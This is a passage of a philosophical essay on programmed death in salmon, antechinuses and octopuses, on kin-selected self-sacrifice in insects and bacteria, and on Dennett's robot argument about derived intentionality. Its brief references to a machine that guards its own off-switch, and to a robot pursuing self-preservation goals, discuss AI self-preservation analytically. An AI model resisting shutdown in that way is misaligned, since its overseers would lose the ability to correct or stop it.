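None of this would count for much if salmon died simply because they were worn out. The experiments below suggest otherwise.

In 1961 O. H. Robertson reported on castrating kokanee before they matured. Kokanee are a form of sockeye salmon that lives in lakes. Normally, hormones from the ripening gonads cause a large rise in cortisol and related stress hormones, which release energy for spawning but also weaken the immune system. The liver, kidneys, heart and gut deteriorate, and the fish die within a week or two of spawning. The castrated kokanee had no such surge, and the longest-lived reached 8.5 years, compared with 4.8 for intact fish. They still aged, and many of the changes that appear within weeks in a spawning salmon appeared in them years later.

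Some male chinook salmon raised in hatcheries, which never made the migration, recovered without surgery after spawning and spawned a second or third time.

In male antechinuses, the rise in testosterone at maturity triggers the changes that lead to death. The body normally produces less cortisol when the level gets too high. *A review of factors influencing the stress response in Australian marsupials* describes how this feedback fails in the breeding season. The blood also contains less of the protein that binds cortisol and keeps it inactive. The unbound cortisol suppresses the immune system, and the males develop bleeding ulcers of the gut, liver infections and outbreaks of blood parasites.

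According to Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez, every breeding male dies, however often he has mated, and only castrated males can survive. Gems and colleagues report that males caught before mating and kept in a laboratory have lived for three years or more. The two accounts do not quite agree. If captivity is enough to save an intact male, reaching maturity alone does not make death inevitable, and something about the mating season must contribute.

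The octopus experiment is the most striking because it began after the animals had bred. A female octopus guards her eggs, stops eating and is usually dead by the time they hatch. In 1977 Jerome Wodinsky, a psychologist at Brandeis University, removed the optic glands from brooding female Caribbean two-spot octopuses that had already stopped feeding. These small glands between the eyes do much the same job as the pituitary gland in vertebrates. Wang and Ragsdale (2018) recount in *Multiple optic gland signaling pathways implicated* that the females left their eggs, began to eat again and gained weight, and some mated. They lived 5.75 months longer than females that kept their glands. But an octopus cannot regrow her ovaries, and Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez note that animals without the glands do not breed again.

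Gems and colleagues collected lifespans from these studies. The figures for the salmon and the octopus are the longest recorded, not averages.

| Animal | Intervention | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokanee salmon, both sexes | Castration before spawning | 4.8 years | 8.5 years |
| Brown antechinus, males | Capture before mating | 1 year | 3 years |
| Caribbean two-spot octopus, females | Removal of the optic glands | 51 days after laying | 277 days after laying |

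Wodinsky concluded that the glands were part of a "self-destruct system", and for decades biologists looked for a single hormone behind it. Wang and Ragsdale found something more complicated when they watched 16 brooding females of a related species, the California two-spot octopus, and compared gene activity in the optic glands at different stages. On average, the mothers ate for eight days while brooding, then fasted for eleven before declining rapidly. As they declined, they left their eggs, slammed into the corners of the tank and, in a few cases, ate the tips of their own arms. Starvation does not explain this, because females of another octopus species can go more than 38 days without food and stay alert.

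After mating, the glands became less active in producing several small proteins that regulate feeding in other animals, and more active in producing steroids. Signals related to insulin changed when the fast began. Wang and Ragsdale had only two gene samples from the final stage, so they could say little about the last days. They and their colleagues later measured the steroids directly. *Steroid hormones of the octopus self-destruct system* (2022) identified at least three chemical pathways that become more active after reproduction. One produces progesterone and a related hormone. Another produces 7-dehydrocholesterol, which is toxic to people at high levels. The University of Chicago's *Changes in cholesterol production lead to tragic octopus death spiral* notes that children with a genetic disorder that raises this substance sometimes injure themselves repeatedly, much as dying octopuses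 do. This suggests that the same chemical may cause the octopus's behaviour, but nobody has shown that it does.

### Programme or side effect?

Biologists often call these deaths programmed. Sometimes they mean only that genes and hormones reliably cause death at a particular stage of life. But the word can also suggest that selection favoured death itself, because animals that died left more descendants than otherwise similar animals that reproduced just as well and lived on. Gems and colleagues call this adaptive death.

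The deaths of salmon, antechinuses and octopuses are clearly programmed in the modest sense that they happen on schedule, follow known hormonal changes, and can be prevented by removing a gland. *Senemorphism* goes a little further and describes a "death strategy", because the animals retain the ability to keep their bodies intact for much longer. That ability is real, but it does not show that dying was useful. Death could be a side effect, as when a car that could have lasted for years crashes at full speed, even though nobody designed the accelerator to wreck it.

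Gems and colleagues think that in most such animals the disease is a by-product of reproduction. The hormones that ruin a male antechinus's immune system also release glucose, which lets him mate for hours without eating. Male sockeye salmon use nearly all their fat and a third of their protein on migration and spawning. In *Reproduction Versus Somatic Growth*, a 1978 study of the common octopus, Ron O'Dor and Martin Wells activated the optic glands of immature animals by removing the part of the brain that normally inhibits the glands. They traced labelled amino acids and found that the muscles made less protein and accumulated free amino acids. This suggests that the gland diverts material from growth to reproduction well before it contributes to death.

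Some animals die from the effort of reproducing, without any special mechanism that kills them. In Death Valley, female desert wood rats grow large because large females have more young, and in very hot summers the large ones overheat and die after raising a litter. Felisa Smith and Eric Charnov calculated that a smaller female would survive but would leave fewer young over two seasons. Overheating is a side effect of large size and does not itself help the offspring.

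Most male northern quolls, larger relatives of the antechinus, die after one breeding season, but they lack the antechinus's hormonal collapse. In 2025, *Sex-specific performance, trade-offs and trait repeatability across the lifetime* reported that males lost body condition and sprinting speed over the season, while their size and bite force stayed the same. The cause of death is still unclear, though other researchers have linked it to lack of sleep.

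If death is a side effect, it can come from the body's preparation for reproduction rather than from mating or laying eggs. A male antechinus dies even if he has hardly mated. The tiny worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a clearer example. Removing the cells that produce its eggs and sperm lengthens its life by about 60%, but mutations that only stop its sperm from fertilising eggs do not. Gems and colleagues believe that the worm wears out its gut by turning it into a yolky fluid that feeds young worms, and that it does this whether or not it has any young.

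The removal experiments cannot distinguish death as a side effect from death as an adaptation, because they stop reproduction as well as death. A castrated salmon lives longer and leaves no young, which is what one would expect on either view. Wodinsky operated after his octopuses had laid their eggs, but they then abandoned the eggs, so he could not tell whether a mother who cared for her eggs and lived on would have done worse than one who died. A decisive experiment would require preventing death while leaving reproduction intact, then counting the surviving descendants. The hatchery chinook show that male salmon can spawn without dying, but those fish had not made the migration upstream.

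The size of the effect is not decisive either. In one comparison that Gems and colleagues cite, castrated male cats lived an average of 8.2 years and intact ones 4.9, a gain of 67%. That is close to the salmon's 77%, although cats breed many times. Intact tomcats roam and fight, so the difference may reflect their behaviour more than how their bodies age. In rats, castration lengthened life by 6% to 22%.

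Death in salmon may be adaptive. A dying fish might release materials that benefit its relatives, and selection can favour such sacrifices under the right conditions. Gems and colleagues regard this explanation as possible but unproven. It is probably not the main cause, since the hormones already explain the death and have an obvious use before the fish dies.

The case is stronger when an animal leaves more descendants because its body is eaten. A male redback spider somersaults into the female's jaws while mating. Being eaten prolongs the transfer of sperm and makes her less likely to mate again, so he fathers more young. The young of the hump earwig eat their mother, and fewer of them survive if an experimenter prevents it.

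The parity argument does not require death itself to be adaptive. Its second premise is that selection shaped self-maintenance by its effects on replication, and a death that merely results from producing more offspring supports this as well as a death that is itself useful. Nor does the premise depend on rare species. The same formula applies to an animal that breeds for thirty years, but its *p*/*c* is too large for selection to favor breeding once and dying. Counting offspring cannot settle whether survival is merely a means from the animal's own point of view.

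Animals that reproduce once and die differ in how well they match Russell's coffee machine, which guards its switch only until the coffee arrives. The brooding octopus is a fairly good match, because she stops eating even when food is in front of her and starts again if her optic glands are removed. The male antechinus is more like a machine that burns out its motor while fetching the coffee. His defences collapse during the mating season, before his task is finished, and he dies of infection while his body is still fighting it.

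## Sterile workers and self-sacrifice for relatives

A salmon that dies after spawning leaves eggs, but a worker honeybee usually leaves no offspring, and she dies if she stings a mammal. If genes spread only through their bearers' own offspring, a gene that makes its bearers childless ought to disappear. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton pointed out that an animal's relatives are likely to carry copies of the same gene, so the gene can spread by making its bearer help them.

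### Hamilton's rule

According to Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping when

*rb* > *c*.

- *c* is the cost, measured as the number of offspring the helper loses by helping.
- *b* is the benefit, measured as the number of extra offspring the recipient has as a result.
- *r* is the relatedness of the helper to the recipient.

*The Meaning of Death* defines relatedness as the genetic similarity between two individuals, relative to the average similarity among all interacting individuals. Two strangers therefore have a relatedness of zero, even though members of a species share nearly all their DNA. In most animals, full siblings have a relatedness of 0.5 and half-siblings 0.25.

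Suppose a bird gives up two chicks of her own so that her full sister can raise five extra chicks. Then *rb* is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, which is more than the two she gives up, so selection favours helping. If the two birds are half-sisters, *rb* is only 1.25 and selection favours raising her own chicks.

When a helper raises its siblings, it is easier to weight both the extra siblings and the lost offspring by their relatedness to the helper. Selection then favors helping if the number of extra siblings times the helper's relatedness to them exceeds the number of lost offspring times its relatedness to them.

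### How many sisters make up for a daughter

In bees, ants and wasps, females develop from fertilised eggs and have two sets of chromosomes, while males develop from unfertilised eggs and have one set, from their mother. Since a male has only one set, all his sperm carry the same genes.

Take any gene in a worker. There is a one-half chance that it came from her father, in which case every sister with the same father has it too. Otherwise it came from her mother, who passes it to half her daughters. If the queen mated with one male, the relatedness between sisters is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If she mated equally with *n* unrelated males, the chance that two sisters share a father is 1/*n*, so their average relatedness is

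*r* = 0.25 + 0.5/*n*.

A worker's relatedness to her own daughter would be 0.5. To make up for one daughter she must therefore raise 0.5/*r* extra sisters.

A worker's relatedness to her brothers is only 0.25, because they get no genes from her father. The last two columns of the table assume that half the siblings she raises are brothers.

| Queen's mates (*n*) | Relatedness to sisters | Extra sisters needed per daughter given up | Average relatedness to siblings | Extra siblings needed per offspring given up |
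|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.375 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 1.67 | 0.275 | 1.82 |

A worker whose sisters share her father seems to do better by raising sisters than daughters, but raising an equal number of brothers exactly cancels this advantage. Unless workers raise more sisters than brothers, their unusual genetics gives them no special reason to help. Termites also have sterile workers, although both sexes have two sets of chromosomes.

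### Monogamy and sterile castes

Boomsma (2009), in *Lifetime monogamy and the evolution of eusociality*, points out that if the parents mate only with each other for life, as in the top row of the table, offspring and siblings are equally valuable to a daughter on average. Any lasting advantage to helping at her mother's nest, however small, is then enough to favor helping. If the mother had ten mates, a daughter would have to raise 82% more siblings than she could raise offspring to do equally well. This is why many biologists think that strict monogamy came before permanently sterile castes.

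William Hughes and colleagues (2008), in *Ancestral Monogamy Shows Kin Selection Is Key to the Evolution of Eusociality*, tested the idea on 267 species of social bees, wasps and ants. They mapped each species' mating habits onto a family tree and inferred those of its ancestors. In all eight lineages they examined, which had each evolved sterile or helping workers independently, the ancestral females mated with one male. Queens with more than two effective mates, such as honeybee queens, appeared only in groups whose workers had already lost the ability to mate and reproduce sexually. These workers could no longer leave and found their own colonies, so a fall in relatedness could not lead them back to solitary life.

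The evidence does not quite establish that monogamy came first. Hughes and colleagues could not tell whether the solitary ancestors were already monogamous or became so as they became social. *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* raises a more serious objection. If nearly all the ancestral species in this group mated once, then the ancestors of the social ones would have too, whether or not single mating mattered to the evolution of social life. The same method would show that all these lineages began with haploid males. E. O. Wilson, who had argued that high relatedness was a result of social life, not its cause, likewise complained in Scientific American's *Monogamy and the Queen Bee* that the study left out many lineages that never became social. The finding about queens with many mates is less vulnerable to this objection, because it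 comes from comparing social species that differ in both respects.

Monogamy may not have been necessary either. *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality* presents a model in which helping could spread even when queens had two or three mates, if colonies were productive enough. But at the productivity the researchers measured in a paper wasp, helping could spread only when queens had one mate.

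Woodford (2019), in *Evaluating inclusive fitness*, traces a wider dispute about Hamilton's theory to a 2010 article in which Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Wilson questioned how much the theory explains. The parity argument probably doesn't depend on the outcome, since the critics also explain sterile workers by natural selection and object mainly to how Hamilton calculates fitness.

### Enforced sterility

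Workers are often not fully sterile. *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies* notes that workers in many species can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into sons, and that workers in only some species have partly or entirely stopped doing so. It is not obvious why a worker should stop, since her relatedness is 0.5 to her own son but only 0.25 to her brother.

Part of the answer is that other workers stop her. Her sisters' relatedness to her son is half their relatedness to her, or 0.125 + 0.25/*n* on average. If the queen mated once, this is 0.375, so workers are more closely related to each other's sons than to the queen's sons, to whom their relatedness is 0.25. If the queen mated with more than two males, workers are less closely related to each other's sons than to the queen's, and they do better if the colony raises the queen's sons instead. Workers in a number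 of species remove eggs that other workers have laid, or attack workers whose ovaries are developing. They may gain from this even when relatedness is high, because a worker that lays eggs does less for the colony.

A worker in such a colony loses little by not laying eggs, since they would probably not survive. Some biologists think coercion also played a part when workers first evolved, with mothers underfeeding some daughters so that helping became their best option. Boomsma (2025), in *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera*, rejects a recent model of this kind, arguing that it describes situations that have not occurred in nature.

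A worker's childlessness is not always a sacrifice, and even when it is, it is only weak evidence against enactivism. A sterile bee is a counterexample to the claim that every organism strives to reproduce, but she eats, grooms herself, keeps warm and escapes from danger, so she maintains herself as well as any other insect. Insects that give up their lives are more useful for the parity argument.

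### Dying for the colony

A honeybee worker's sting has barbs that catch in mammal skin. When she pulls away, the sting and venom sac tear out of her body and she dies, but the sac keeps pumping venom. *Queens stay, workers leave* points out that a queen has a smoother sting, which she can in principle use repeatedly. The soldiers of *Globitermes* termites and the workers of the ant *Colobopsis saundersi* rupture their own bodies and cover attackers with a sticky secretion, which no queen of either kind has been seen to do.

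Hamilton's rule predicts this difference between castes. A queen who died fighting would lose all her future offspring, whereas a worker has few or none to lose and saves a nest full of relatives. Age also matters. Granato and Foster (2020), in *The Evolution of Mass Cell Suicide in Bacterial Warfare*, note that in several insect species old workers carry out the suicidal attacks, when they have the least left to contribute in other ways. They contrast these insects with lemmings, whose mass suicides are a myth and would make no evolutionary sense.

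Ant pupae provide more detailed evidence. In *Altruistic disease signalling in ant colonies*, Dawson, Hoenigsberger and colleagues (2025) studied the invasive garden ant *Lasius neglectus*. When a worker pupa has a fatal fungal infection, adult workers cut open its cocoon, bite it and disinfect it, which kills the pupa before the fungus can spread. The workers detect these pupae by waxy chemicals on their surface, but it had been unclear whether the chemicals were a by-product of the disease or a signal from the pupa.

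The researchers infected some pupae, gave others a sham treatment, and kept each pupa either alone or with two workers. Two of the chemicals increased only in infected pupae that had workers with them. If the chemicals were a by-product, infected pupae should have produced them in both settings. Because ants rub these substances off on each other, the researchers had fed the workers sugar containing a heavy form of carbon so that they could subtract the workers' contribution. Infection switched on the pupae's immune genes whether or not workers were there, so the immune response alone did not produce the signal.

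The researchers then coated healthy pupae with extract from the signalling ones, and workers opened more of these than of pupae coated with a control extract. The result was only just statistically significant for worker pupae (*p* = 0.0496) but clearer for queen pupae coated with the same extract (*p* = 0.0145).

Infected queen pupae did not signal, despite receiving about ten times the dose of fungus. They had much less need to signal than worker pupae did, so this need not be selfishness, even though a future queen has far more to lose. The infection grew steadily in worker pupae, while in queen pupae it peaked and then fell to about a third of its highest level. The signal therefore seems to depend on the immune system failing to control the infection. A pupa keeps defending itself while it can still recover, and brings about its own destruction only when the fungus would soon have killed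 it anyway.

### Bacteria that burst

Since autopoiesis fits single cells best, a bacterium that destroys itself is harder for enactivists to explain than a bee that does.

Cell suicide in single-celled organisms also used to puzzle biologists. Cells in an animal's body routinely kill themselves, for instance when they are damaged, but the surviving cells carry the same genes. When a bacterium kills itself, the whole organism dies. *The concepts and origins of cell mortality* describes how biologists abandoned the assumption that selection must always eliminate such suicide as reports of it accumulated.

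Some strains of *Escherichia coli* make colicins, toxins that kill closely related strains. The genes for them are on a plasmid, a small piece of DNA separate from the chromosome. One gene makes the toxin, and another makes a protein that protects the cell from it. A third makes a protein that breaks open the cell's membrane, which releases the toxin and kills the cell. DNA damage turns the genes on, but the cell makes the membrane-breaking protein only when they are very active, so it builds up a stock of toxin first.

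In a strain growing by itself, only a small fraction of cells turn these genes on. Granato and Foster wanted to know how many would burst when a rival strain attacked with a toxin that damages DNA. They had to distinguish cells that had burst themselves from cells the rival had killed, so they used bacteria that glowed green when the colicin genes were active and added a dye that enters cells only through broken membranes. The rival's toxin kills cells without breaking their membranes, so a green cell that took up the dye had burst itself.

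At one concentration of the rival's toxin, about 85% of the cells burst, after making colicin for around 50 minutes. At the highest concentration only 6% did, because the rest died too quickly to respond. The researchers also grew the two strains next to each other in thin colonies. About half a millimetre in from the edge facing the rival, 97% of the cells burst within six hours. More than 1.2 millimetres in, fewer than 1% did, which left many survivors to benefit from the counter-attack.

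To find out what the bursting cells had given up, Granato and Foster exposed otherwise identical bacteria without the plasmid to the same toxin. At the concentration that had caused the most bursting, most of these cells died anyway. The *c* in Hamilton's rule was therefore close to zero, and even a small benefit to relatives would be enough for selection to favor bursting.

An enactivist can reasonably say that such cells had already lost the ability to maintain themselves. But if a doomed cell's goal is to go on existing, we might expect it to spend its last hour on repair. These cells instead used their ribosomes, which normally make the proteins that keep them alive, to make a weapon and a protein that destroyed their own membranes. This switch is also as well regulated as anything else a bacterium does, which is awkward for Bich's proposal to base purpose on regulation.

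The few cells that burst when no rival is attacking may be a harder case, because no enemy toxin has doomed them. *Evolutionary Stabilization of Cooperative Toxin Production* describes this as altruism, in which a fraction of the population dies and the rest benefit. But some of those cells may already have had serious DNA damage, so it is uncertain how much they lost by bursting.

It is also not entirely clear whose genes cause the bursting. Some plasmids can copy themselves into other bacteria, and what helps a plasmid spread may not help its host. An enactivist might therefore describe bursting as something a foreign piece of DNA does to a cell. This description would not fit every case, since the plasmids in Granato and Foster's experiments could not transfer themselves, and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* has genes for a similar behaviour in its chromosome. An enactivist who gave it would also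 concede a good deal to Dawkins, who held that the interests of a replicator and its vehicle can differ.

### Bacteria that die when a virus infects them

A phage, a virus that infects bacteria, typically makes the cell produce new copies of the virus and then bursts the cell to release them. If the cell dies before the copies are ready, its neighbours escape infection. But the neighbours benefit whether or not they carry a gene for dying early, so it is not obvious how such a gene could spread.

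Berngruber, Lion and Gandon (2013), in *Evolution of suicide as a defence strategy against pathogens*, worked out what should happen in a well-mixed population. Let *f* be the fraction of bacteria with the suicide gene, *g* the rate at which bacteria reproduce, and *k* the proportion of that reproduction that carrying the gene costs. With only suicidal and ordinary bacteria present, the fraction changes at the rate

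d*f*/d*t* = −*f*(1 − *f*)*gk*.

This can never be positive. The virus does not appear in the equation because it reaches both types equally often and infected cells of both types die. At best the gene does not reduce its carriers' fitness, and its frequency drifts. But if bacteria stay near their own descendants, a suicidal cell mostly protects other cells with the gene, which then encounter fewer viruses than cells without it.

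They tested this with a natural *E. coli* gene called *lit*. Its protein is inactive until it comes into contact with a protein from the phage's coat, and then it cuts up a molecule the cell needs to make proteins. The researchers mixed equal numbers of bacteria with and without a working *lit* gene. In liquid, the share of bacteria with *lit* fell with or without the phage. On agar plates, where bacteria form colonies, their share also fell if the researchers left the plates alone, because the virus hardly spread. It fell too if they thoroughly mixed the bacteria under a layer of liquid. But when they shook the plates with steel beads for 30 seconds, which spread the virus without breaking up all the clusters, the ratio of *lit* bacteria to the others rose 2.8-fold.

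That figure comes from three repetitions, and its 95% confidence interval, 0.9 to 4.7, just includes no advantage. However, an earlier experiment had a similar result. For *Success of a suicidal defense strategy against infection in a structured habitat*, Fukuyo, Sasaki and Kobayashi engineered *E. coli* to cut up its own DNA when a particular phage infected it. They started with one suicidal cell for every thousand ordinary ones. After infection, there was one for every ten in soft agar, but in liquid the suicidal bacteria became even rarer. The fall in liquid was probably due to chance, because mutants resistant to the phage were more likely to arise first in the much larger ordinary population. Even in agar, the suicidal bacteria could not eliminate the others, which benefited from living next to them.

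Relatedness in Hamilton's rule depends on whether the cells that benefit from a suicide are more likely than average to have the gene for it, not on how similar the cells are overall. In a well-mixed flask they are no more likely to have it, so the suicide gene lost in liquid even though Berngruber and colleagues' competing bacteria were nearly identical. This result counts against the argument in *Toxin–antitoxins and sigma factors may optimize the fitness of free-living bacteria* that, because bacteria reproduce by dividing, relatedness within a population is close to 1 and Hamilton's rule reduces to *b* > *c*.

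Self-sacrifice can evolve with very little relatedness if the individual that dies would have left few descendants anyway. Suppose an infected cell would leave 0.01 descendants on average if it didn't kill itself, and that its early death lets its neighbours leave ten more. Selection then favours suicide whenever *r* is above 0.001. *Altruism can evolve when relatedness is low* (Refardt, Bergmiller and Kümmerli, 2013) reports a similar result in *E. coli* infected with a phage that always kills. Selection favoured suicide even as relatedness approached zero, because infected cells had almost no chance of reproducing.

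This makes such suicides easier to explain, but it also makes them smaller sacrifices. Biba, Makarova and colleagues (2025), in *Ecological determinants of altruism in prokaryote antivirus defense*, modelled a wide range of conditions to see how often a cell that kills itself really gives up almost nothing. In 20% of the environments they tested for competition, suicidal cells were not outcompeted in a well-mixed population, because they killed themselves only when they had virtually no chance of dividing again. In most of the others, cells that never killed themselves took over, because the suicidal cells were giving up a real chance of reproducing. Suicide could last there only if the population was divided into groups. When the researchers simulated separate groups with some migration, groups with more suicidal cells grew larger and sent out more migrants, and the suicidal type won in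 all five runs. Cells that give up a real chance of reproducing matter most to the parity argument, but so far the evidence that such cells exist comes from a model.

Some microbiologists doubt that the cells are killing themselves. Fernández-García and Wood (2023), in *Phage-Defense Systems Are Unlikely to Cause Cell Suicide*, argue that most of these defences slow the cell's metabolism, which makes it harder for the virus to multiply. A cell that shuts down for a while and then recovers is maintaining itself, much like a bacterial spore. The usual test is to add enough viruses to infect nearly every cell. If the defence works by suicide, the whole culture should then stop growing or collapse. *Structure-functional characterization of Lactococcus AbiA phage defense system* reports that two defences long classed as suicidal probably do not work that way. *West African–South American pandemic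 Vibrio cholerae encodes multiple distinct phage defence systems* reports a more ambiguous result for a defence in the cholera bacterium, where infected cells stopped growing and stayed intact for several hours before bursting.

The doubt does not apply to every case. When Berngruber and colleagues added ten viruses per cell, the culture with *lit* collapsed sooner than the one without it, so the gene was killing cells before the virus could. Colicin producers clearly die when they break their own membranes.

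Even so, most bacteria spend most of their lives taking in food, repairing damage and dividing. Granato and Foster stress that releasing toxins by bursting is not the norm across species. Natural selection also favours self-destruction only if enough relatives survive to benefit, which limits how common it can become. In Biba and colleagues' model, the best strategy involved less suicide when viruses were more abundant, perhaps because too few healthy cells would remain to rebuild the population. The genomes of 5,121 species of bacteria and archaea fit this pattern. Species with twice as much DNA for fighting off viruses had only about one and a half times as much for defences that shut down or kill the cell.

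## Dennett's argument that human purposes are derived from genes

Salmon, worker bees and bursting bacteria show that selection can favour traits that destroy the body carrying them. They don't settle whether the purposes of such a body really belong to its genes. The closest published precursor to the parity argument is Daniel Dennett's 1987 chapter *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality*, which compares people with a robot built to keep its owner alive. The chapter is about meaning, not survival, so the parity argument has to add to it.

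### Original and derived intentionality

In philosophy, intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, and so is the sentence "It is raining". The sentence has its meaning only because English speakers use it that way. John Searle calls this derived intentionality, and holds that beliefs have original (or intrinsic) intentionality, which does not depend on anyone's interpretation. On his view, a computer's states are like the sentence, because they mean something only to the people who program and use the machine. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, describes this as one of the most influential arguments against the claim that computers can think.

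The standard reply is that the intentionality of computers is not derived after all. Dennett instead argued that human intentionality is derived too.

Dennett reports that the argument began in a discussion with the philosopher Jerry Fodor and others about how a mental state can be mistaken. He suggested starting with a simple case, a vending machine that accepts a fake coin. Fodor immediately replied that the case was irrelevant because Searle was right that such artefacts have only derived intentionality, and Dennett set out to argue against this reply.

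### A coin detector in Panama

Dennett retold the argument in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). An American drinks machine contains a device that tests coins. A US quarter puts the device into a state that Dennett calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Certain metal slugs also put the device into Q. The device obeys the laws of physics whether it receives a quarter or a slug, so accepting a slug is a mistake only because the people who built and use the machine want quarters.

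Now suppose someone ships the device to Panama. Panama's quarter-balboa coins from 1966 to 1984 match US quarters in weight, thickness, diameter and material, because American mints struck them from the same stock. Nothing inside the device has changed, but a quarter-balboa is now the right coin and a US quarter is a slug.

Dennett asks when the meaning of Q changed. He imagines that the device has a counter, which stood at 1,435,792 when it left the United States and which nobody reset. The count doesn't settle whether acceptance number 1,435,793, the first in Panama, is correct. He thinks that depends on whether anyone selected the device for its ability to detect quarter-balboas. If the new owners chose it for that, the acceptance is correct. If the device arrived by accident, the acceptance means nothing, though the device may gain the new function as people come to rely on it.

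His next example is a frog, whose eyes respond to small, dark, moving spots and trigger its tongue. In the wild, the spots are usually flies. Dennett imagines that zookeepers rescue the last frogs of a species and feed them by launching pellets past them. Frogs that are better at spotting pellets eat more and leave more offspring. After enough generations, it is reasonable to say that the frogs' eyes detect pellets, although they didn't start doing so at any particular moment. Natural selection gave the eyes this new function, the role the owners played in the Panama example.

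In the last case, a person is carried off in her sleep to a planet with animals that look exactly like horses but belong to a different species. She wakes, sees one and thinks "a horse". Dennett attributes to Hilary Putnam, who devised this kind of thought experiment, the view that she is mistaken because her word refers to the species on Earth. Dennett replies that if she had never needed to distinguish the species from its lookalikes, nothing in her mind had settled which of them she meant. His general point in the 1987 chapter is that no "deeper facts" fix what our thoughts mean when their functions leave it open.

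In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, a reply to critics, Dennett (1993) explains that he chose a device as simple as the coin detector so that nobody would disagree about it. His opponents then have to say which feature of the human case brings in a different principle. One candidate is that the woman could learn that the animals are not horses and correct herself, whereas the coin detector could not. That is a big difference, but it concerns what she will mean after learning more, and Dennett's claim was about what she meant before.

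### The robot and its sleeping owner

The coin detector shows how meaning can depend on function, but not that a more sophisticated artefact could have purposes of its own. Dennett uses a second thought experiment to argue for that.

Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century and can do so only by lying in a capsule that keeps your body just above absolute zero until 2401. The capsule will need energy and protection for over four hundred years, and you can't rely on your descendants to look after it. Even in a good location, a fixed installation could not move if someone decided to build a freeway there, so you put the capsule inside a giant robot that can move away from danger and look for energy and repair materials.

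Because you will be unconscious, the robot has to make its own plans. Other robots, carrying other sleepers, will compete with it for energy. It will often have to decide quickly which of them are worth cooperating with and which are parasites. It will work out secondary goals from its main goal of preserving you, and some of these may take a century to pursue. They may also turn out badly for you. Another robot might persuade yours to give up its mission for a different one, or even to destroy itself.

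Anyone who thinks that artefacts have only derived intentionality must say that you are the source of everything the robot's states mean, however far its projects drift from your interests. Dennett calls this "client centrism". He then points out that, in Dawkins's picture, a human body is also a survival machine, built to preserve genes until they can replicate. The argument goes roughly as follows:

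1. If a robot built to preserve its owner has only derived intentionality, that is because it exists to serve something else.
2. Natural selection designed people as survival machines for their genes.
3. So, by the same standard, people have only derived intentionality.
4. But what people mean and want is real.
5. So intentionality can be derived and still be real, in a robot as well as in a person.

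An opponent could stop at step 3 and conclude that nobody really means anything. Dennett expects few people to accept that conclusion and recommends going on to step 5. A sufficiently complex robot would then have real intentionality even though it began as a means to someone else's end.

The second step is the weakest, at least if "for their genes" means the same as "for its owner". The owner wanted to reach 2401 before the robot existed, whereas genes have never wanted anything. Dennett answers in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts* (1990) that natural selection has no intelligence but still favours some designs over others for reasons that a biologist can state. Eagles have wings because wings are good for flying, whether or not anyone had the idea first. This seems right, but it explains why wings exist without identifying anyone whose purpose they serve.

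Genes also differ from the owner in that the robot could run with an empty capsule, whereas a cell constantly uses its genes to make the molecules that keep it alive. This makes it less natural to think of genes as an outside party that the body serves, which is close to Weber and Varela's objection to Dawkins.

Dennett is not entirely consistent about where human intentionality comes from. In one passage that Nanay quotes, it derives from the intentionality of natural selection, and in another from that of our "selfish" genes. The parity argument depends on the second version, because natural selection is a process and bodies do not exist to preserve it.

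### From meaning to a stake in survival

Dennett concludes that the meanings of our thoughts are derived. The parity argument addresses a different question, whether an organism's survival is its own concern. Dennett wrote that our intentionality is derived in just the same way as that of "our robots (and even our maps and books)". A map of Norway is about Norway, but nothing is good or bad for the map. A person and a map could therefore both have derived intentionality, even though things can be good or bad only for the person.

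The parity argument requires two premises beyond Dennett's conclusion. The first is that an organism derives the purpose of survival from its genes, just as it derives meaning from them. The second is that a purpose a system derives from elsewhere is not its own concern.

Dennett's work supports the first addition fairly well. In a 1990 essay that Nanay quotes, he wrote that signals from the inner ear are about balance only because of their role within the body and how that role "contributes to its self-preservation". So self-preservation is part of his standard for what a signal means, and selection built the body to preserve itself as a means of replicating its genes. *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds* (Dennett, 1994) likewise describes people as "self-sustaining physical mechanisms" that natural selection designed.

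Dennett's account is close to enactivism. Varela holds that sucrose becomes food because of what it does for a bacterium maintaining itself, and Dennett similarly holds that a signal is about balance because of what it does for a body preserving itself. They disagree about whether self-preservation serves a further purpose.

Dennett does not support the second addition. He argued that derived meanings are real and that people have them, so he would presumably say the same about a derived concern for survival. Someone who uses his argument to show that this concern is derived, and then concludes that it is not really the organism's own, has to reject the part of his view he cared about most.

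A defender of parity can still accept the second addition for the sake of argument, because some opponents, such as Bekkers and Ciaunica, rely on it. But this does not work against enactivists whose only objection is that an AI system does not produce its own parts.

Some of these enactivists might accept Dennett's robot. It searches for energy and repair materials, so it does much more to maintain itself than Russell's coffee machine. Dennett, too, says the robot's intentionality is real partly because it is skilled at self-protection and self-control. His example therefore gives little support to the case for machines that have a goal and an off-switch but do nothing to maintain themselves.

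### Can natural selection play the part of the designer?

In his 1994 postscript, Dennett called the underlying biology uncontroversial and attributed philosophers' resistance to a "naive anti-Darwinism" in the humanities. That may explain why some of them dismissed him, but it does not answer critics who accept the biology and question the conclusions he draws from it.

Nanay, one of these critics, points out that having a causal explanation does not make something derived. His shirt is white partly because he avoided spilling coffee on it that morning, but nobody would say that its colour is derived from his care with the coffee. A computer's intentionality is derived in a stronger sense, because the programmer's design is enough to explain what the computer is supposed to do. Dennett therefore needs natural selection to explain just as fully what minds are supposed to do. Nanay gives two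 reasons to doubt that it can.

His first objection comes from the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argued that selection only removes organisms and never creates their traits. Suppose a mutation gives a useful trait to a sister but not to her brother. The brother dies, and the sister has a daughter who inherits the trait. The daughter has it because her mother passed on the mutation, and her uncle's death made no difference. If Sober is right, selection does not explain why any individual has the traits it has.

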